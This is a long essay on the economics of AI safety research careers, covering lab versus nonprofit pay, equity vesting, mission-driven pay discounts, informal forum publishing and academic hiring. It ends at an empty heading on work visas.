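The midpoint of Anthropic's pay range is about 3.5 times that of Timaeus's, but the jobs differ. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in the office, in one of the world's most expensive regions. Timaeus hires remotely and adjusts pay for location. Posted ranges also don't show where most salaries fall within them.

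Base pay also leaves out what may be the larger part of Anthropic's offer. The company first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the value of staff options and share awards at that price among about 5,300 employees, and gets an average of $43.9 million. (This is a gross figure, before option holders pay for their shares.) At least 400 early hires stood to have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*

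Those sums are a poor guide to what a new recruit would get. Early staff received their shares when the company was worth far less, while someone who joins now receives them at roughly today's price. That price can also fall. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the first public trade was at $111.50 and that the shares closed at $81.91 five days later, a drop of 27%. Still, METR and Timaeus are nonprofits and have no shares to offer.

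### Who can take the offer

Anthropic wants candidates for this job to have significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, to have contributed to some experimental AI research, and to know something about technical AI safety. It conducts all the interviews in Python. Candidates need a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but no other credentials.

Most interpretability and evaluation researchers could meet these requirements. Some of the staff at Timaeus could too, even though few employers look for expertise in singular learning theory itself. Timaeus's research scientists use PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit, to run experiments on models with up to tens of billions of parameters. An agent foundations researcher who has spent five years writing proofs would probably fail the Python interview.

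Outsiders have even fewer openings because labs mostly hire from inside for production work, which builds safety measures into the models that customers use. Outsiders therefore compete mainly for research jobs. According to MATS Research, production work requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop, including navigating a large company codebase. MATS Research recommends that training programs give fellows access to large shared codebases so that more of them can compete for production jobs.

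Labs hire some people for conceptual work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a funder of AI safety research to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Carlsmith had led a team that investigated the funder's main beliefs about AI and written long reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers. A philosopher without such a record would find it much harder to get that job.

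Newcomers can also enter through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which doesn't require a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). The main technical requirement is strong Python. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes a four-month program in which fellows work full-time toward a paper or similar result. The stipend is about three times the weekly rate at MATS, though MATS also provides housing.

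### Where trainees end up

Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety, and that many others do safety work elsewhere. The fellowship therefore resembles a long job trial, and Anthropic looks for applicants interested in a permanent role.

Independent programs offer a less direct route into labs. MATS followed up with participants in the spring 2024 extension of its program. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but by December MATS had found no clear case of any of them succeeding. A third of participants were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% had not found work.

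The market has grown a lot since then. MATS says about 80% of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field, but it does not say how many work at labs. In a 2025 MATS survey, most respondents in nearly every cohort appeared to have a tie to a frontier lab. That share seems too high to be a hiring rate, because successful alumni were more likely to respond and MATS does not define the category. So nobody outside the labs has a good estimate of how likely a trained safety researcher is to get one of these jobs.

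### Why small differences in skill can mean large differences in pay

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that annual pay for AI researchers ranges from around $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for a few stars at frontier labs. Epoch AI argues that the stars need not be hundreds of times better than other researchers to earn this much. It uses the economist Sherwin Rosen's explanation for the earnings of top performers, which requires that one person's work can reach a very large market and that several slightly worse people can't replace that person.

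Both conditions plausibly hold at a frontier lab, where a single improvement to a model can reach every user and there is too little computing power to test every idea. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two results.

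Suppose each result is worth $20 million to the lab. The star is worth $20 million more than the very good researcher, and rival labs will bid up the star's pay toward that amount. The same difference in skill is worth only $100,000 to a nonprofit whose funders value each result at that amount. The nonprofit can't outbid the labs even if it judges talent perfectly.

Small advantages can also multiply. If good research requires four skills and someone is 20% better at each, that person is about twice as productive (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

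Epoch AI says it has no good way to measure researcher quality, so it can't test how much of the pay gap this explains. Some stars also manage teams or know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run. Epoch AI's estimates cover AI researchers in general, and safety researchers probably benefit less because the commercial value of their results is often harder to see. Still, the argument suggests that an alignment researcher whose pay would triple at a lab need not be three times as good as colleagues who would get no offer.

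### What lab demand does to nonprofits

Under Acemoglu's wage formula, a lab can raise pay at a nonprofit without hiring anyone. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $400,000 a year to a nonprofit and its funders, and the researcher's outside option is worth $200,000. If the two sides split the difference evenly, the wage is $300,000. If a lab then offers the researcher $350,000, the wage rises to $375,000. A $3 million salary budget then pays for eight such researchers instead of ten.

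If the lab offers $450,000, the nonprofit would have to pay more than it thinks the work is worth to match it. The researcher will leave unless the mission is worth at least $50,000 a year to them. Many researchers accept less pay for a mission, so labs attract them less strongly than the pay gap suggests.

METR's salaries have risen roughly as this model predicts. In a listing from about 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By 2026 the bottom of its general research range was at least $250,000, and its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* has also offered $21,000 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. Competition from labs is the most likely reason for the salary increase, though METR may also be looking for more senior people than before.

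Timaeus's salaries have not kept pace. Its staff may care more about their particular agenda or have fewer offers from labs, or its funders may not pay for higher salaries. The salary band alone can't show which of these is the reason.

Losing a senior researcher can harm a group by more than the cost of a replacement. MATS Research found that many organizations have money to grow but too few senior people to supervise newcomers. If a group has two senior researchers who each supervise four juniors, and one leaves for a lab, half the juniors lose their supervisor. The group also has less reason to train another senior researcher if a lab is likely to hire that person. Becker described the US military as having the same problem with its pilots, though it had a much larger budget.

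A lab's job offer makes it easier for a researcher to admit that an agenda is failing. Suppose two people each earn $150,000 working on the same agenda, and only one has another offer, a standing one of $350,000 from a lab. If their results are disappointing, the one with the offer can say so and leave for better pay. The other might face a year of grant applications, and so has a reason to ask for more time.

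A good research agenda can also end too soon when researchers can easily leave. If a fifth of a team leaves each year, about a third of the original members remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This matters most for theoretical work that may take five years to produce results.

Labs also influence what newcomers learn. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. For its track in experimental research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. Within the technical share, mathematics made up 7% of the total score, and machine learning and software engineering together made up 28%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 in every category would therefore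 drop to 64 overall if their experience was in a distant area.

MATS has a separate track for theory, and engineering is useful in experimental work. Its mentors come from nonprofits and governments as well as labs, so it didn't choose these weights only to please labs. But a student who wants to keep every option open would benefit from learning engineering before decision theory.

### Equity, contracts and the next exit

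Leaving a lab job may be expensive. Staff usually receive their shares gradually, which is called vesting, and lose any unvested shares when they leave. Many companies also have a "cliff", a minimum period before any shares vest. Usually, the first 25% vests after a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

OpenAI has reduced the equity that employees lose by leaving early. It shortened its vesting cliff, the time employees must stay before they receive any equity, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI made a similar change. A new employee who is due $1 million in shares over four years and leaves after 11 months would get nothing under a one-year cliff, but would keep about $229,000 if the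 shares vested monthly from the start. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) cites a report that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fear of losing their job before they had any equity. The same protection might make it easier for new safety researchers to raise objections.

After the first year, the cost of leaving depends mostly on how the share price has changed. Suppose the price doubles in the first year of a $1 million grant. The researcher can leave with $500,000 in vested shares, but the rest will vest at $500,000 a year for three more years, instead of the $250,000 a year originally promised. Moving to a rival lab that offers the same salary and $250,000 a year in new shares would leave the researcher $750,000 worse off over those three years. The same move would cost nothing if the price had stayed flat. With the doubled price,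 moving to a nonprofit that matched the salary but offered no shares would leave the researcher $1.5 million worse off.

Unvested shares make it hardest to leave companies that are doing well. They are a bigger obstacle to joining a nonprofit than to joining another lab, because rival labs can pay to make up the loss. Epoch AI mentions $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers.

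Non-compete clauses could be a further obstacle, but whether they can be enforced depends on where someone works. California law voids most of them, which protects staff in San Francisco, though people who leave must still keep trade secrets. English courts can enforce them if the terms are reasonable, so researchers in London may have less freedom.

### Less lock-in, or dependence on the labs

A job at a frontier lab reduces a researcher's risk of being stuck on one agenda. The topics in Anthropic's listing include scalable oversight, defenses against attacks, tests of models before release, and the possible moral status of AI systems. A researcher who loses faith in one topic could move to another and keep their salary and colleagues, as Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did. Most of the engineering skills also transfer to other labs and to METR.

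The opposing argument is that researchers trade dependence on an agenda for dependence on a few companies with similar interests. Anthropic says it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", so staff choose from topics the company has already chosen. If all the labs lost interest in a topic at once, specialists in it would lose their outside options as well as their jobs. Each year on the job also adds to researchers' knowledge of their lab's internal systems, which is a skill specific to that lab.

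Labs can also draw safety researchers into other work. When MATS surveyed its early alumni, three said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Three is a very small number, but Anthropic's fellowship now has tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, as well as in safety.

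Both arguments are probably right, but about different people. Lab demand gives an interpretability researcher at a small nonprofit a real alternative, even if they never use it. After four years inside a lab, the same person may find it easy to change topics but hard to work on anything that no lab wants. The theorist gains little in either case, because the labs were never likely to make an offer.

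Anthropic's public share sale may have freed some of its staff from this dependence. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would leave. Some people leave without waiting for such a sale. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But a researcher with $5 million after tax could spend $150,000 a year for over 30 years, and so work on an agenda that no lab or funder would support.

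## Why researchers accept lower pay for a mission

Some alignment researchers turn down a frontier lab's salary even though they have no shares to live on. Economists would call the pay they give up a compensating differential, a difference in pay that offsets something workers like or dislike about a job. A mine has to pay more than a warehouse for equally skilled work if most people prefer to work above ground. Likewise, a job that people find worthwhile can pay less.

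The idea goes back to Adam Smith, but the evidence for it has been mixed. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes a 1980 review that found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". One difficulty is that people who can get high salaries also tend to get pleasant jobs. If the best lawyers in a city have both the highest pay and the nicest offices, a comparison of lawyers will suggest that nice offices raise pay. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, explains that following the same workers over time reduces this bias but has revealed others.

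### Several job offers to the same scientist

For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc, a temporary research post, and asked about every long-term job they had been offered. His main sample covered 164 offers made to 66 people. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the scientist could publish, how strongly the employer rewarded publishing, and whether the scientist could continue their postdoctoral projects.

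Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, sets out the reasoning behind this design. In slightly simplified notation, the salary on offer is

*g* × (*b* + (*f* × *p* − *a*) × *S*)

where *g* is the scientist's ability and *S* is 1 if the job allows open science and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms describe a scientist of ability 1. Such a person produces *b* in a secretive job and *p* more in an open one, collects a share *f* of that extra output, and would give up *a* in pay for the freedom.

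Suppose *b* is 100, *p* is 20, *f* is one half and *a* is 25. A secretive firm offers 100 to a scientist of ability 1 and 140 to a scientist of ability 1.4, while an open firm offers them 85 and 119. More able scientists get more out of open science, so suppose the more able one takes the open job and the other takes the secretive one. Someone who compared the two employees' pay would conclude that open science pays 19 more, even though the open firm offered the first scientist 15 less and the second 21 less.

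Stern's data had the same pattern. Jobs with more open science paid less when he compared offers to the same person, but not when he compared different people. The discount remained when he excluded university jobs. Rejected offers were also comparable to accepted ones, which makes it less likely that the low or high offers weren't serious.

The design controls for differences between people but not for every difference between jobs. If firms that allow publishing also have shorter hours, researchers may be accepting some of the discount in exchange for the shorter hours. The sample is also small, at 66 biologists.

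### Who pays, and for what

Later surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much pay they would give up. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industry jobs with and without the freedom to publish. Some regarded publishing as a burden. Those who valued it mainly as a way to get other jobs wanted less extra pay to forgo it than those who wanted to advance science.

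Scientists who accept low pay for career reasons are trying to improve their outside options. Sauermann and Roach suggest that they may later demand higher pay or leave. An alignment researcher who takes a badly paid job to build a reputation might do the same, so accepting low pay is not, by itself, good evidence of commitment.

A larger survey of over 1,900 doctoral candidates, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), challenges a simple reading of Stern. More than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing for no extra pay, while others would refuse at almost any price. Candidates who thought themselves very able wanted a larger raise to give up publishing, but they also wanted higher pay when they could publish. An employer therefore can't count on hiring the best people cheaply by letting them publish.

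Part of the pay gap between universities and industry also reflects differences between the people who work in each. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) finds that the gap shrinks from 28% to 13% after accounting for personal characteristics and for scientists' choice of sector. Academics who spent more time on research could expect lower salaries in industry, while those who spent more time on development could expect higher ones. Some academics who appear to sacrifice a lot of pay would not have earned much more elsewhere.

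Evidence from the wider labor market suggests that how well a job suits a person matters more than how pleasant it is in general. *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* used a survey of 20,000 people in Denmark who had changed jobs and were asked what pay they would need to go back. Those who moved to a job with 10% higher pay lost 5% in the value of everything else about the work. Only 0.7 percentage points of that loss came from differences between firms that affected all workers, and the rest came mostly from how well the job suited the person. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026), in *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, found that high-wage firms were no worse to work for on average. That is compatible with individuals giving up pay for work that suits them in particular, as a research agenda might.

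Scientists may also accept lower pay for control over their own work. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which universities let scientists choose their approach and firms do not. Suppose a scientist would work for 100 with a free choice, would disagree with the firm's choice 40% of the time, and would need an extra 30 to make up for working on an approach they disagree with. The firm has to pay 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 112. This makes universities the cheaper place for early research, where the payoff is distant and most ideas fail. Nonprofits that let theorists choose their own problems may have the same advantage over frontier labs.

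### When staff share the mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modeled employers and workers who both care about a mission. A project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort determines the chance of success. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. With suitable units, the percentage chance of success equals the bonus plus the value that the worker personally puts on success. If the worker has no good outside option, the employer's best bonus is

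(employer's value of success − worker's value of success) / 2

or nothing, if the worker cares more than the employer does.

Suppose success is worth 60 to a research group. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 30 and succeeds 30% of the time, so the group gains 0.3 × (60 − 30) = 9 on average. A worker who values success at 20 gets a bonus of 20 but succeeds 40% of the time, and the group gains 0.4 × (60 − 20) = 16. The group pays less and gets more effort, so it does best to hire people who share its particular mission.

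Outside offers limit this saving. An employer must pay a worker with a good alternative enough to stay, but can still pay less than it otherwise would by the amount the worker values the mission. Besley and Ghatak cite research on American hospitals that fits the model fairly well. Nonprofit hospitals relied less on performance bonuses for managers than for-profit hospitals did, but tied top managers' pay more closely to economic results as competition increased.

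The same matching makes it harder for a group to change its mission. In this example, the group's average gain is the square of the sum of the two values, divided by 400. Suppose the leaders find a new mission that they value at 70 but the present worker values at only 5. The sum falls from 80 to 75, and the group's gain falls from 16 to about 14. The leaders should keep the old mission even though they think the new one is better. A new group whose leaders also valued the new mission at 70, but whose worker valued it at 20, would gain about 20.

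Besley and Ghatak use the loss of motivation that follows a change of mission to explain why public agencies often resist innovation. They expect the problem to fade as people who prefer the new mission replace those who don't, so an organization may do badly just after a change but do well later. Donors who demand a change of mission can cause the same loss of motivation. When MIRI turned to policy work and its agent foundations researchers left, both sides may have avoided years of half-hearted work.

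The model treats workers as equally able and their motivation as fixed. But the researcher who cares most about an agenda is sometimes not the best at it, and researchers can lose their enthusiasm after a bad year.

### Attachment to a cause and to an agenda

A researcher can care about reducing AI risk in general, about one theory of how to do it, or about both. Suppose someone values working on their present agenda at 30 a year on top of their pay, and values working on AI risk in any form at another 10. A rival safety group with a different agenda offers 25 more in pay. The researcher stays, because moving would add 25 and lose 30, while the 10 would be the same at either group.

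A colleague with the opposite values, 10 for the agenda and 30 for the cause, would gain 25, lose only 10, and accept the offer. If an advertising company made the same offer, each researcher would lose 40 and turn it down, so their friends might well think them equally devoted.

Attachment to the cause moves with the person to any job that serves it. Attachment to the agenda stays behind, as a specific skill does, and makes leaving costly in the same way. (Albert Hirschman's term "loyalty", an attachment that delays leaving, covers both.)

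Attachment to an agenda and specific skills have opposite effects on pay. Employers tend to pay people with specific skills more than they could earn elsewhere, whereas people who love an agenda will work on it for less. A researcher with both might earn 120 and be able to earn the same elsewhere. An outsider who looked only at salaries would conclude that this person would lose nothing by leaving, but the researcher would give up work they value at 30 a year.

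Attachment can also disappear faster than a skill. If new results convince the researcher that the agenda won't work, its value to them may drop from 30 to 5 within a week, and the offer of 25 more becomes attractive. That researcher was never locked in; they stayed because they thought the agenda was promising. Someone who simply loves the mathematics might still value the agenda at 30 after the same results, and would stay for reasons mostly unrelated to its prospects.

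### What people in the field have given up

There is little direct evidence on how alignment researchers weigh pay against mission. Nobody seems to have given them a survey like Sauermann and Roach's, so most of the available evidence comes from pay policies and personal accounts.

When the team behind LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, became Lightcone Infrastructure, it announced that it would pay 30% less than industry. Someone who could earn $450,000 in industry would get $315,000. If the $450,000 estimate is right, anyone who accepts must value the job at $135,000 a year or more beyond the salary. The policy is unusually informative because it ties pay to the outside option. But Lightcone mainly builds things that researchers use, and its staff may be more attached to the community than to any theory of alignment.

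Carlsmith's account of leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic describes benefits of the old job other than pay. Open Philanthropy gave Carlsmith long-hoped-for time to work out what to think about AI, supported open inquiry, and made allowances for Carlsmith's independent writing. Carlsmith gave up that job but stayed concerned about AI risk, first investigating the danger and then helping to shape a model's character. This looks like attachment to the cause. Demski's preference for staying in agent foundations after leaving MIRI looks more like attachment to an agenda, although Demski may simply have judged it the most useful work.

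People can be committed to a cause without being committed to one employer, as a case from outside AI safety shows. In *Voluntary Salary Reduction*, Jeff Kaufman reports handing back part of his salary at a mission-driven employer, and raising the amount from $15,000 to $135,000 a year in August 2025. He stopped in March 2026 because, although he was still willing to give up the money, he wanted more choice about where to donate it.

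### Other reasons for low pay

A low salary may involve no sacrifice if the researcher has no better offer. This is plausible for some theorists but less so for people who can do machine learning. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US earnings records for 42,000 AI researchers. Among those who left universities permanently for industry, earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia, and they wrote 65% fewer papers a year. These researchers had all found industry jobs, so others might not do as well. The higher pay may reflect more valuable work as well as compensation for publishing less.

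Pay may also be low because funders and founders think it ought to be. A reader of Lightcone's announcement questioned its 30% pay discount, which they would have understood if money had been short. AIM, a charity incubator outside AI safety, gives a clearer example in its *Public service announcement*. Founders in its program set their own salaries out of their grants, and those salaries clustered in a narrow range even though the founders' circumstances differed a lot. AIM took this as a sign that founders had not been basing their pay on need.

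Low pay also selects for people who can afford to accept it. Suppose two researchers value a mission equally, but one has savings and the other supports a parent. If only the first can take the job, an observer may wrongly conclude that the first is more dedicated. AIM used to pay participants in its programs £1,900 a month by default. It now lets them choose the amount and expects most to choose between $2,000 and $5,000. It has also asked people who stayed away because of the pay to reconsider.

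Each explanation predicts something different:

- If outside options are weak, records of all the offers researchers received, like Stern's, would show few that paid more.
- If norms hold pay down, salaries should rise when funders change their advice, even if nobody threatens to leave.
- If wealth decides who applies, staff should have more savings or family support than equally committed people who didn't apply, and higher pay should bring in applicants with less.
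- If the mission matters most, researchers with and without savings should turn down better-paid offers at similar rates.

A survey could also separate attachment to the cause from attachment to the agenda by asking researchers how much they would need to be paid to move to another safety agenda, and how much to leave the field. If both people in the earlier example earn 120 now, the one attached to the agenda would ask for 150 to switch agendas and 160 to leave the field, while the one attached to the cause would ask for 130 and 160. Respondents should assume that retraining is free and that they would be just as good at the new work. Otherwise their answers would reflect the loss of specific skills as well as attachment.

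## Informal publishing and the way back to a university

Some scientists want to publish mainly because papers help them get their next job. This may be one reason the biologists Stern studied accepted lower salaries for the freedom to publish. Many alignment researchers post their work on online forums instead of publishing papers, or keep it private. If they later apply to a university, the hiring committee may have little to judge them by.

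### What a publication tells a stranger

A paper accepted by a selective journal or conference is good evidence of skill because weak researchers find it hard to get one. Suppose 100 people apply for a post and 20 of them are strong researchers. If 12 of the strong applicants and 8 of the other 80 have such a paper, then 60% of the applicants with a paper are strong, compared with 20% of all applicants. A hiring committee can use this evidence without knowing anyone in the applicants' field.

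University hiring depends heavily on evidence of this kind. *Postdoc positions at IRIF (CNRS and U. Paris Cité)* (2026), an advertisement on Theoretical Computer Science Jobs, asks for a list of publications, a research summary and at least three references. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees ask applicants to attach three papers. The committees use these papers to judge past work and a research statement to judge future work. The full publication list only helps to show that the applicant has enough experience to carry out the research plan.

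Other committees count papers. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) repeats the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." As a department chair, Fortnow had candidates upload a single paper, but was not sure anyone always read it.

A committee of mathematicians can check an alignment theorist's proofs but may not know whether the problem was worth solving. A forum post is harder to assess because no editor has accepted it and the committee may not know which commenters are experts. The committee can't assess work that has been kept secret.

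Insiders and outsiders can judge the same work very differently, as they did with MIRI's research. The funder Open Philanthropy once reviewed some of it and compared the total to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A donor to MIRI thought this unfair, partly because framing a new problem can be harder than solving it, but also found some of MIRI's writing unclear.

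### Where each kind of work appears

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Nobody seems to have counted how many forum posts later became papers. The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers doesn't show this, because posts are shorter and one paper may draw on several of them.

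Work that appears only on forums is easy for outsiders to miss. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed safety research and acknowledges that it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although they are central to parts of the field.

Interpretability and evaluation researchers have the easiest route to formal publication because their experiments suit machine learning conferences, which publish a good deal of safety research. Evaluation researchers can also release their tests for others to run, so an employer can check the work without relying on a reviewer. Staff who build safety measures into a lab's products may have no work they can show employers, although the lab's name on a CV probably helps.

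Agent foundations fits these venues less well. *An Alignment Journal*, the Alignment Journal's plan for a new journal, argues that machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities, while traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Workshops accept some of this work but don't provide the formal publications that academic careers require.

Some informally published alignment research may fit better in philosophy. In August 2026, LMU's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) announced a free, open-access journal covering decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI. A paper on updateless decision theory could plausibly appear there, though it might help its author more with a philosophy department than with a computer science one.

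### Arguments for and against informal publishing

The main attraction of a forum is speed. A researcher can post an idea and get useful criticism the next day. The Alignment Forum's founders said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but that the internet allowed much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

Researchers can also post half-formed ideas on forums, which is useful in agent foundations, where they often don't yet know how to state the problem. Other researchers keep results private because publishing them might help someone build more dangerous AI.

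Formal papers also take a lot of time. The people who turned one forum post about agent foundations into a paper estimated that the conversion took roughly 90 to 150 hours, on top of perhaps 50 hours for the post itself. Some of that time went into better explanations and citations, but some went into page margins and an academic style that added nothing. A researcher who expects very powerful AI within three years may reasonably prefer to spend those hours on the next idea.

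One participant in a discussion under *Publish or Perish* took the opposing view, that authors too easily convince themselves that their posts are real progress. Reviewers might quickly find that the work repeats earlier research or that the author has not thought it through. Many people in the field have never written a peer-reviewed paper, and they can't move to more academic outlets later unless they learn how. Another participant doubted that sending more papers to machine learning conferences was the answer, even if authors do put too little effort into explaining their work.

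Whether a researcher should publish informally depends on their existing record. A tenured mathematician loses little by posting on a forum. Someone who starts posting there straight after university may, after five years, have an excellent reputation among a few hundred people and almost none elsewhere. If their research agenda then loses its funding, many of the people who could vouch for them may also be looking for work.

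Secrecy makes this dependence worse, because only colleagues have seen the work. This was part of Abram Demski's difficulty after leaving MIRI. A former colleague can still vouch for the secret research, but that helps only with employers who trust the colleague.

### Why references work better inside the field

Safety employers trust the word of a colleague they know more than publications, partly because supervisors are scarce and a bad hire would waste their time. Employers told MATS Research that generic academic recommendations are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant", so the reference has to come from a safety researcher whose standards they know.

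If a strict mentor would recommend 16 of the 20 strong applicants in the same group of 100, and 8 of the other 80, then two-thirds of those recommended are strong. A recommendation from a professor who recommends everyone provides no information, so the chance that a recommended applicant is strong stays at 20%.

A university that has never heard of the mentor can't tell whether the mentor is strict. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the letter raises the chance that the applicant is strong from 20% to only 29%. An employer that knows the mentor is strict would put that chance at 67%.

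Academic recommendation letters also follow conventions that outsiders may not know. According to Fortnow, computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, and experienced readers correct for this. A letter from a safety researcher that includes frank criticism could therefore look like a warning.

Employers suggested to MATS Research that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow's research judgment, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows move between safety groups, but it would help much less at a university, at least until academics had seen enough of these evaluations to recognize a good one.

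### A journal, a conference and university posts

Iliad, a nonprofit that supports foundational alignment research, is helping to set up an academic journal for the field. The organizers began with a trial run at the first ILIAD conference in 2024, which had about 120 attendees. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes the aim as creating a central venue to connect academia with the alignment community.

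The editors of the Alignment Journal want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This suits agent foundations and learning theory. They will usually reject benchmark papers, evaluations with no theoretical advance, and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model. The journal would therefore most help theoretical researchers, who now have the fewest formal outlets.

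A reviewer will write a public summary of each accepted paper, covering its strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. A hiring committee could read the summary to learn what a specialist thinks of the work. The journal also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper, and to recruit some of them from neighboring disciplines. A mathematics department would probably give more weight to an endorsement from an outside mathematician than to one from a colleague working on the same research agenda.

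But the journal may not accept the most speculative work. A reader of an earlier announcement, also called *An Alignment Journal*, asked about very abstract philosophy, and the organizers replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Another reader warned that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" would make ordinary academics feel the announcement was not meant for them. The organizers said this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to be more conventional.

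Around September 2026, the journal was taking papers by invitation only and planned to open to everyone in October. Its advisors include well-known academics, but it will need years of good papers before its name means much to a hiring committee. It also began with only a year of main funding. Accepted papers are meant to stay online if it closes, though an article in a defunct journal might impress few people.

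Conferences let academics meet alignment researchers in person. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for a five-day agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, on topics including decision theory, causality and logical induction. They planned for about 35 people. ILIAD's *Announcing* advertised a broader mathematical conference in Berkeley that August for more than 100. A professor who spends a week working with someone can later write a recommendation letter that other professors will trust. But these events are small, and many attendees probably know each other already.

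Some academics work on alignment from permanent university posts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the journal's senior editors, leads an alignment research group at MIT. But there seems to be no count of alignment researchers who moved from nonprofits or independent work into faculty posts, and the journal's boards include no clear example. Daniel Murfet moved in the opposite direction. Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who leads a mathematical research agenda, works at nonprofits.

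Jacob Tsimerman, an advisor to the journal, works on AI safety at OpenAI while remaining a professor at the University of Toronto. He won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 2026, and a researcher with that record hardly needs a new journal to return to a university.

University hiring is also uneven. *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), on Computational Complexity, a blog that Fortnow co-writes, reports that financially sound universities are doing most of the hiring, while many others have cut back or frozen theirs. The strongest theorists should still find good jobs, but the next tier may struggle. The post advises candidates to discuss AI in their applications because departments need people to teach new AI degrees. That need could help an alignment researcher with teaching experience and some conventional papers.

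### AI-written papers

Just as some alignment theorists are trying to publish more formally, AI is making publications weaker evidence of skill. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems even if they don't understand the problems or the field.

In the earlier example, 60% of applicants with a selective paper were strong. Suppose that with AI, 18 of the 20 strong applicants and 48 of the other 80 get one. Then only 27% of applicants with a paper would be strong, barely better than the 20% expected from choosing at random. The change may be smaller in practice, because selective conferences can limit how many papers they accept. But their reviewers have many more papers to choose from. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The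 STOC list shows 1,665, even though each author could submit at most five.

The 2027 STOC rules are meant to make authors show that they understand their work. Submissions are public and must carry the authors' names, and the authors must explain each paper in a video of about 20 to 30 minutes. They may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the concern that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers.

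Hiring committees have a similar problem. Fortnow expects authors to word their statements about AI use carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once those statements affect hiring. Many recommendation letters now also seem to be AI-generated, so committees learn less from them about what a candidate did.

Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty, who want committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward and to test more thoroughly how well candidates understand their research. One suggested test is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board. This should help an alignment theorist who has written little but understands that work well. Huiberts, who publishes about one paper a year, argues that applicants have no reason to add a quick AI-written paper if the committee reads only three.

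However, the same guidelines let committees consider any number of works from before July 2026. Theorists who wrote papers in those years have a record less open to doubts about AI's role. Those who wrote forum posts can still turn their old ideas into papers, but the papers will have a later date and count toward the limit of three.

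## How work visas tie researchers to employers

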